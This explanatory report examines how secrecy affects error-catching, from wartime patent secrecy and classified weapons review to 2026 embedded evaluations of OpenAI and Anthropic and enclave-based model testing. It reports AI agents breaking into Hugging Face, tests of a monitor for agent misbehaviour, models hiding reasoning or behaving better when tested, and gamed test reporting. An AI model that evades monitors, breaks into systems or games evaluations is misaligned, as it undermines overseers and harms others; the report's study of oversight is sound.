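*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates how much wartime patent secrecy harmed other inventors. Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for about five years, but one filed in 1945 for only months.

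Gross used this difference to separate the effect of secrecy from the quality of the inventions. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and checked whether the gap between them changed with the length of secrecy. A simple comparison would mislead because officials chose important work to keep secret, and secret patents later received over one and a half times as many citations as typical ones.

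Among inventors without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. This pattern did not appear among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, which supports the view that secrecy itself caused the difference. The loss of citations was mostly temporary. It appeared in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, then faded.

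Firms with a high share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was concentrated among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, which wouldn't show up in patent records, but Gross thinks they more likely cut research because small firms reacted most.

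Du Pont's product catalogues provide a separate check. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The finding about small firms probably applies to AI evaluation groups, which also have few other projects to turn to if the government restricts one. The contractors are a more hopeful precedent. Gross found no detectable loss of citations to their secret patents, perhaps because they could ask permission to share inventions with trusted suppliers. Having the government as a customer may also have helped.

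The size of the effect is a poor guide to AI safety, because researchers in that field publish papers and seldom apply for patents. The wartime programme was also unusually broad, covering about one patent application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. But a delay of three or four years would probably do more damage in AI, because it would span several generations of models.

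### The break in scientific exchange after 1914

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when scientists could no longer read each other's work. The First World War cut off researchers in Germany and its allies from those in Britain, France and later the United States, and Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Library stamps at Harvard show that a German chemistry journal that used to arrive after 26 days took about 500 days in 1917.

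The economists combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war didn't fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists stopped citing new enemy work because they had lost access to it, not out of hostility.

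Iaria and colleagues compared the output of fields that had relied on the best foreign research with that of fields that had relied on domestic research. American biochemists, who had depended on work from the other camp, published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists. The result held when they accounted for the intensity of the war and left out chemists, many of whom had moved to weapons work. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%.

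The 30% does not apply to the invented project, because the war cut off whole countries for years, whereas the team would withhold a few transcripts and one set of test results. Its cleared members could still read everything others published, so the loss would fall on outsiders. A rule that excludes researchers by nationality, such as the export directive of June 2026, is closer to the wartime case, although that directive lasted only 18 days.

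The finding about the top 1% is more useful for the team because it implies that the damage depends heavily on which results researchers withhold. Hiding one important new method for testing models could harm the field more than hiding a hundred routine transcripts. The team should therefore try hardest to publish its methods, even where it keeps the answers secret.

### What the team gains

Some of the work, such as scoring the weapon answers, is impossible without classified expertise. The agency's list helps less, because the team could test the model on other controllers without it. But the list identifies the controllers a real attacker cares about, which a fictional utility might not include.

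Secrecy can also persuade owners to share systems and information they would otherwise withhold from testers. A water utility might let the team attack a copy of its real network if it knew customers and hackers would never see the result. A developer might provide a version of its model without safeguards and describe past failures it has never made public. A confidentiality agreement is enough for much of this. Classification adds protection against FOIA requests, which matters if an agency will hold the records and no other exemption clearly covers them.

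Secrecy may also limit what attackers learn. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Stems from secret patents were no more common than the others in patent texts and books until 1945, when the government lifted the secrecy orders and use of those stems jumped. This is good evidence that the orders kept new technology out of print, though it can't show what foreign spies learned. Secrecy about the AI model would probably protect less, because an attacker with an account can ask the model the same questions.

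For the invented project, classification is therefore unavoidable for the weapon questions, possibly worthwhile for the agency's list and hard to justify for the biology. The team should start the open cyber tests and apply for the two clearances on the same day. If the model can't break into the fictional utility by the time the clearances arrive, testing it on the real controllers may not be worth the effort.

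## How errors are caught inside government secrecy

The two cleared members of that team could set up a controller wrongly, letting the AI model break in more easily than it could at a real water utility. If the work were open, a stranger might download the code and notice the error. Because it is classified, the agency that paid for it largely decides who can read it, and those readers may share the team's training and assumptions. Another team can't repeat the test without the secret list and an approved computer system. Officials who act on the result may hear one sentence about it in a briefing, without the data that might make them doubt it.

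### Why extra readers sometimes don't help

If each reader independently finds an error with probability *p*, the chance that it escapes all *n* readers is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each reader independently has a 20% chance of catching an error, three readers will all miss it 51% of the time, ten readers 11% of the time and 20 readers about 1% of the time.

Colleagues don't read independently, though. Suppose everyone at a laboratory misses the same 30% of errors, perhaps because they all learned the same method, and each reader finds the other errors 29% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. Three readers would then all miss an error 56% of the time, and 20 readers would miss it 30% of the time. Adding more colleagues wouldn't lower that 30%, but adding one outsider who doesn't share the blind spot and has a 20% chance of finding any error would cut it to 24%.

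Someone also has to act on what readers find. If the person in charge corrects only half of the errors reported, 20 independent readers get an error corrected 49% of the time, the same rate as three readers whose reports always lead to a correction.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for classified AI tests. But they suggest what to look for in any system of secret review: how many people read the work, how different those readers are from its authors, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

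### What governments use instead of open criticism

The US government has several substitutes for open criticism, including inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head.

| Check | Who sees the secret material? | What can they force? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review at the weapons laboratories | Cleared scientists, often from another laboratory | Nothing; laboratory directors and military customers decide |
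| JASON | Cleared scientists, who rely on what agencies give them | Nothing; they make recommendations |
| Inspectors general | Investigators with a legal right to all relevant information | Access, at least on paper; they can only recommend corrections |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Members and cleared staff, who rely heavily on what agencies tell them | Testimony, new laws and budget cuts |
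| ISOO | Inspectors who check markings and classification guides | Declassification of wrongly classified information |
| Classification appeals panel | Senior officials who review the disputed document | Declassification, unless the president overrules them |
| Whistleblower channel to Congress | An inspector general, then the committees if the complaint goes forward | A decision on whether an eligible complaint is credible, within 14 days |

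### Peer review at the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories, design the explosive part of American nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how the two laboratories have checked each other's work since explosive testing stopped in 1992. The report calls a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate" peer review, and without such tests the laboratories have to rely much more on expert criticism.

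The two laboratories use different computer codes and models of how plutonium behaves. Both trust their results more when the results agree, and they look for the reason when the results differ. This has settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium. The method works because every model has flaws, and two teams with different models are less likely to be misled by the same one.

Under a process that began in 2008, each laboratory director can ask a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons he is responsible for. The team uses its own models and reports directly to the director, who uses its findings and his own designers' reply in his annual letter on the condition of the weapons. No funding depends on the outcome, and directors told the National Academies that the process works because neither laboratory wins or loses. In an earlier competition to design a new warhead,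 each team criticised the other's design in front of a large meeting of officials, which improved both designs but left lasting resentment.

The clearest success was at Sandia, a third NNSA laboratory, which designs the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Its staff had made a mathematical error concerning a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a weapon. In-house reviews missed it, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study ageing plutonium, and both Los Alamos and Livermore adopted it.

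The laboratories chose these examples themselves, and nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. The examples are good evidence that outsiders can find what insiders overlook, but they don't show how often. Each laboratory takes part in roughly 800 reviews a year, and about half of them are entirely internal.

Reviewers also can't make anyone act on their findings. The Air Force or the Navy sometimes didn't fix a reported problem, perhaps because of cost. In one case at Sandia, a more rigorous review would probably have persuaded the production team to pay for a better repair.

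The laboratories' independence may also weaken as staff move between them and officials encourage them to share codes. The National Academies found in 2015 that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when or how to conduct reviews, except for major ones.

### JASON

JASON is useful because its members are scientists who can hold high clearances without working for the agency they are assessing. But it needs a sponsor, and it nearly lost one in 2019. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Pentagon cancelled the competition for JASON's next contract two days before the old one expired, without giving a reason. NNSA kept the group going for another year. The Federation also quoted a letter of objection from members of Congress from both parties, and reported that Congress directed the Pentagon that December to make a new arrangement.

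JASON was still working in 2026. Congress had ordered its report *Plutonium Aging* (2026), on whether the plutonium cores of American weapons are wearing out. JASON found that the cores are ageing slowly and that the changes don't call present performance into question. It also warned against relying too much on statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes, and called for rigorous outside review before such analyses influence major decisions.

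The public has a two-page summary of JASON's review, which is unclassified but labeled for NNSA and its contractors only. The public copy has a redaction code used in FOIA releases, so someone probably obtained it through a request. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, notes that JASON also encouraged NNSA to continue establishing the capacity to make new cores. Outsiders can read this recommendation, which is expensive to carry out, but not the measurements behind it. JASON relied on information from the laboratories whose research it was reviewing.

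In May 2026, the Pentagon sought a contractor to organise JASON's four annual meetings and run a secure facility for the group (Washington Headquarters Services, *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services*, 2026). The notice isn't a contract, but it suggests that the Pentagon intends to keep using JASON. There seems to be no public sign that anyone has asked JASON to review the classified AI benchmark.

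### Inspectors general and Congress

The law entitles the inspector general for the intelligence agencies to direct access to all the information the job requires, however secret. But the *Semiannual Report* (2026) from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. The office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the headquarters of the Director of National Intelligence. It often has to request them through units that may be close to the people under investigation or led by them.

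The office can recommend changes but can't order them. It had 84 recommendations open at the end of the period and had closed 23 in the previous six months. The 30 new recommendations mainly concerned financial records and plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. An office with this kind of experience would probably be better at finding a conflict of interest in an AI testing programme than at finding a badly designed test.

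The NSA has its own inspector general, who could examine the cyber benchmark. During the same period, the intelligence community's inspector general was reviewing the NSA inspector general's inspection programme. Neither the programme nor the review is known to have covered AI testing.

The congressional intelligence committees receive a classified version of the semiannual report. In February 2026 Congress extended access to the subcommittees that write the defence budget, which can withhold money from an agency that ignores a problem. Committee members usually can't check a technical result themselves, but Congress can order someone else to check it, as it did with the plutonium study. The same approach would suit the AI benchmark.

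### Whistleblowers with clearances

A cleared employee who thinks a secret result is wrong can take it to Congress under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, but can't lawfully take it to a newspaper. The employee sends a complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still take the complaint to the committees, but has to follow the director's security instructions.

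The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven such complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. Three didn't meet the legal definition, two came from people who weren't entitled to use the process, one was withdrawn, and one was still open. In one of the three rejected cases, more evidence arrived after the 14 days. Some of the complaints concerned personal employment disputes or had little evidence behind them, so these figures don't show that the office rejected good complaints.

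The rules would exclude many AI testers. Only current and former staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can use this process. Those agencies include the NSA but not the Commerce Department, so a CAISI employee would presumably have to go to Commerce's inspector general or use another route. An NSA employee would also have to show a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity. An honest mistake in scoring a commercial model might not qualify, even if it made a dangerous model look safe.

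The office also finished six investigations into alleged reprisals during the period and upheld one in part. The low success rate could mean that most claims were weak or that reprisals are hard to prove. Four of the six case numbers begin with "23", which suggests that those cases had been open since 2023. An employee whose own agency rejects a reprisal claim can request an outside panel, but 28 requests were still under evaluation in March. Someone deciding whether to report an error can therefore expect a long wait for help if they face reprisal.

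### Challenging the classification itself

ISOO and the appeals panel can help catch errors indirectly, because declassifying a test result lets more people check it, but they can't decide whether the result is correct. The panel's decisions bind the whole government, and agencies must include them in their classification guides. In August 2026, ISOO issued new procedures under which staff will look for appeals whose outcome could settle many others and check that agencies have updated their guides.

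This could help AI researchers, since one ruling might open a whole type of test result. But the panel has a long backlog, so a ruling on a particular model would probably come after its developer had replaced it. The Information Security Oversight Office also carries out few inspections, with five on site in fiscal 2024.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for 81-millimetre rockets. The department was right about the tubes. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme since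 1991.

Much of the evidence was available before the war. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq had used in rockets in 1996, and the Energy Department circulated a report with those dimensions within the government in August 2001. But two leading rocket analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center said they hadn't received it. The center judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its view. The two agencies' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because one had relied on the other.

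The CIA also passed up an easy check. One of its officers suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts even treated evidence that the tubes were for rockets as an Iraqi cover story, which made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

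Cleared officials could see the disagreement despite the secrecy. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which combined the agencies' views, recorded that the Energy and State Departments thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. The CIA also told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed. But the Energy Department accepted the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of a report about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. One of its analysts later told a presidential commission that the department hadn't wanted to say otherwise before the war. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the wider conclusion.

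According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), senior officials spoke publicly in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed about the tubes. After the institute revealed the dissent, officials admitted that it existed but tried to discredit it.

In July 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the Senate Intelligence Committee called the Army center's work a "serious lapse". In March 2005 the CIA still hadn't published a corrected assessment, although its analysts by then agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets.

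The presidential commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment disputed this, pointing to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning an informant known as Curveball. His invented account of mobile biological weapons factories was another major part of the case against Iraq. The commission may be right that nobody told analysts what to write, but colleagues who saw those two lose their positions had a reason not to voice their own doubts.

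### What classified AI testing has

Secrecy was only partly to blame for the mistake about the tubes. It may have kept the Energy Department's report from some of the people who needed it, and it kept outsiders from checking the measurements. But several people inside the system had the right answer, and nobody was required to settle the disagreement with a test. At Sandia, the reviewer reported a mathematical error that others could verify, and the Air Force acted on it.

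| Feature | Sandia's safety signal | Aluminium tubes | Classified AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone from another institution review the work? | Yes | Yes | None known for the cyber benchmark; NNSA tests Anthropic's models, but nobody is known to check NNSA |
| Did reviewers see the evidence? | Yes, by inference, since the reviewer found an error in the mathematics | Some did, but two key analysts missed a crucial report | Unknown; agencies may share assessments "as appropriate" |
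| Did anyone make the deciding check? | Yes | Not before the war | Unknown |
| Did someone with the power to act do so? | Yes, the Air Force | No | The NSA director could, but would be correcting the NSA's own standard |
| Was disagreement cheap? | Probably | No, with a war approaching | Probably not, since a result can delay a product launch |

The blanks in the last column don't prove these features are missing. The NSA may have a second team that checks its benchmark, and the public might not know. The outside assessors Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists article would add readers from other institutions. But the agencies would still make the decisions, as they do when they approve cloud services, so an assessor could find a mistake and be unable to get it corrected.

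The laboratories' method would be easiest to copy in tests of AI models for nuclear risks. NNSA could have Los Alamos and Livermore score the same answers separately, then publish only how often they agreed. That would reveal nothing about weapon design, and if the two laboratories often disagreed, outsiders would know not to trust the scores. For the cyber benchmark, a second cleared team could write its own tasks for the same threshold and see whether the same models passed.

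A second team would probably catch a scoring mistake, which resembles Sandia's error. Agreeing on what a score means for a real attack is harder because it depends on judgement, as the argument about the tubes partly did. Recording dissent wasn't enough in 2002. A better rule would let dissenters name one practical check and require the agency either to carry it out or to explain its refusal to the intelligence committees. An analyst who thought the test network was unrealistically weak could then ask the agency to rerun the same model on a better-defended network. That is usually much easier than finding out how a foreign government plans to use a shipment of tubes.

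## Outside checks on research that companies keep secret

A rival weapons laboratory or an inspector general can sometimes examine a classified result that looks wrong. A company's private research usually gets no such check unless the company invites a reviewer, and the company can then set the terms of the review. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to embedded evaluations, in which outside researchers work inside a company with access to its internal systems and documents. How much the public should trust the results depends on who chooses and pays the reviewers, what they see, who controls publication, and whether anyone checks the company's fixes for the problems found.

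### The summer pilot at OpenAI

From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were at OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises".

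The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. If the summary doesn't mention part of the monitoring system, a reader can't tell whether the researchers found nothing wrong there, left out a finding for brevity or had to remove one.

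UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that the two nonprofits said they hadn't designed the pilot to give the public full transparency. That is a good reason to withhold the 61 pages, because details of a monitoring system would help an agent or an intruder evade it. But it doesn't justify hiding the redactions, since learning that OpenAI had removed two passages about network settings wouldn't help anyone evade the system.

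OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. They had also tested the system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was still expanding it. Repeating the attacks on the current version would show whether the patches work, and would probably take much less than three weeks.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood better publication terms for another project that summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Readers have to trust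 the reviewers' judgement of what was important, but they at least know that somebody outside the company made it.

A report can also be incomplete without any redactions. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much to read. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong or missed key details.

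### OpenAI's November agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can discuss |
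| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, results and staff; about six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
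| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a public definition | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

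A separate rule covers conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a system log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which the summer pilot didn't allow.

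The rules about which staff Apollo can talk to are more worrying. OpenAI approves these people in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who knows something embarrassing about OpenAI is unlikely to want the company involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

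METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system, which could also check the summer's patches. Thezvi notes that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. This is a significant gap because outsiders can't see whether staff keep the published commitments.

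Critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes the case most forcefully. But the terms are better than they were a year earlier. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that results from testing before a model's release needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards.

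### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic began by showing reviewers the evidence behind particular reports. For a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

METR later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample and questions made it weak evidence. This is a good sign that a reviewer with confidential access can still publish an unwelcome verdict. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the public version.

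Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, which is almost the opposite of OpenAI's list of approved employees.

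Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions that fall into narrow categories, fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they hide. Anthropic's other reviewers have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

- At the lowest, reviewers investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
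- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
- At the highest, which only METR has, they get employee-like access with similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which is probably the chapter readers can check least for themselves. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after this review, but it would be better to grant at least the right to disclose redactions now, because SecureBio doesn't need more access to say that something is missing.

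| | OpenAI pilot | OpenAI, November | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | OpenAI | OpenAI, which often approves individual team members too | Anthropic |
| Who pays them? | METR takes no fee; unclear for Redwood | METR takes no fee; unclear for the others | METR takes no fee |
| What do they see? | Code, documents and some staff, under supervision | Selected material for each project | Most of what internal risk staff see |
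| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact, and reviewers couldn't disclose it | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain the effect | METR, apart from narrow redactions it can contest |
| Does anyone verify fixes? | Not by the time of publication | No announced requirement | No announced requirement |

The last row is the easiest to improve. A company could agree at the start that the reviewers will return after a fixed period, repeat their attacks and publish how many still work.

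### Money, access and leaks

METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations and public money. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could afford to lose any one project.

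Other reviewers have closer ties to the companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of it and hold no stake in it. But Faculty, one of its chosen evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Thezvi compares Goodfire's role at OpenAI to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

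Even unpaid reviewers depend on developers to invite them back. METR and Redwood edited the tone, emphasis and structure of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls. A redaction statement can't show this kind of pressure, because nobody has ordered the reviewers to remove anything.

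Companies also have legitimate concerns about outside evaluators. An evaluator who works with several developers could reveal one company's training method to another, deliberately or by accident. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

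According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, the companies discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. As late as October 5, they were also seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

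Some precautions barely reduce reviewers' independence. Reviewers can use company devices, and METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Having a manager observe interviews is much more harmful, because employees will be less candid. A ban on working at two laboratories would reduce leaks, but it could also make a small evaluator dependent on one company and prevent it from noticing that another company's practices are much safer.

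The hardest disputes are about information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. If a new training method taught a model to hide its reasoning, readers would need to know about the method to understand the risk, but rivals would want to know about it too. Neither the company nor the reviewer is well placed to settle such a dispute, so they could name a third person in advance to read the disputed passage and decide whether a less revealing description would be enough.

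### Testing without showing the secrets

A company would have less reason to fear leaks if reviewers could test a model without receiving it. The reviewers may also have secrets, such as questions about pathogens that they don't want the company to train on. Cryptography and special hardware can protect both sides' secrets.

The method starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different number, and finding two files with the same hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is far beyond any computer. A reviewer can therefore fix a test set *D* in advance by publishing

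*c* = H(*r* ‖ *D*),

where H is the hash function, *r* is a long random string and ‖ means joining the two together. The published number reveals nothing useful about the questions. The random string matters because someone who suspected that the reviewer was using one of ten known question sets could otherwise hash all ten and look for a match.

The test itself runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the person who owns the machine. A full test would go like this:

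1. The reviewer publishes a hash of the questions and the scoring rules.
2. The company publishes a hash of the model, including its weights, instructions and safety filters.
3. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on it.
4. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program, and both sides check the signature.
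5. Each side sends its encrypted files to the enclave, along with keys that only the enclave can use.
6. The enclave decrypts the files, confirms that they match the published hashes and runs the test.
7. It releases a signed result, such as "the model refused 940 of 1,000 requests", together with the hashes, and deletes everything else.

Anyone can check the signature. If the hardware is sound, the signature proves that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model and got a result of 940. The company can't swap in a safer model halfway through, and the reviewer can't secretly drop questions after seeing the answers.

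The signature doesn't prove that the test was any good, because the enclave would also sign a meaningless score. The thousand questions might be easy to refuse, or the scoring program might count an evasive but dangerous answer as a refusal. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Reviewers can partly deal with faulty questions by hashing each question separately and combining the hashes, so that they can later reveal a few questions and prove that these belonged to the original set. Suppose 10% of the questions are faulty and an independent expert reads 20 of them, chosen at random after the test. The expert then has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of seeing at least one faulty question. The expert may need to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the reviewer should replace those 20 questions before the next test.

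A company could also run many tests and publish only the best result. If an unsafe model has an independent 10% chance of passing each test by luck, it will pass at least one of ten tests 65% of the time. The remedy is to publish the hashes before each run and report every run, including failures. Customers also need a way to confirm that the model they use is the one that passed, because later retraining the model or changing a filter produces a system with a different hash.

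Enclaves also have physical weaknesses. In October 2025, academics demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to forge a result. The attack needs physical access to the machine, so the company being tested shouldn't host it.

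A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs, which would avoid the need to trust a chip. Such proofs are still very slow to produce for language models. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a thousand runs would take about ten days, and frontier models are much larger.

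OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the enclave approach with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using a small public model and public biology questions as stand-ins for secret ones. The trial was a sensible first step, but it provides little evidence about the cost or security of running a frontier model this way. CAISI has also worked with OpenMined, though there seem to be no published results, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June.

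This approach suits narrow questions with a numerical answer. It can't replace the METR team at Anthropic, because nobody can write a program in advance that notices a worrying remark in a meeting. The two would work well together, because embedded reviewers could inspect the questions and the scoring, and the enclave could prove that the company used the versions they inspected.

### What the law adds

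Contracts and enclaves do not help if a company refuses to be tested. As of late 2026, laws require large developers to disclose more than before, but much of the information goes to governments and stays confidential.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't require developers to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain the incident reports or the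 summaries under California's public records law.

The Act is stricter about redactions than the OpenAI pilot's terms were. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Companies could apply these rules to reports by outside evaluators, since they already have to follow them for their own documents.

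New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Officials should learn of problems sooner as a result, but they will need to follow up because a report written in three days will often be incomplete.

California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, including Slack messages, which none of OpenAI's assessors can read. Lawsuits are slow, though, and a judge may seal the most sensitive records.

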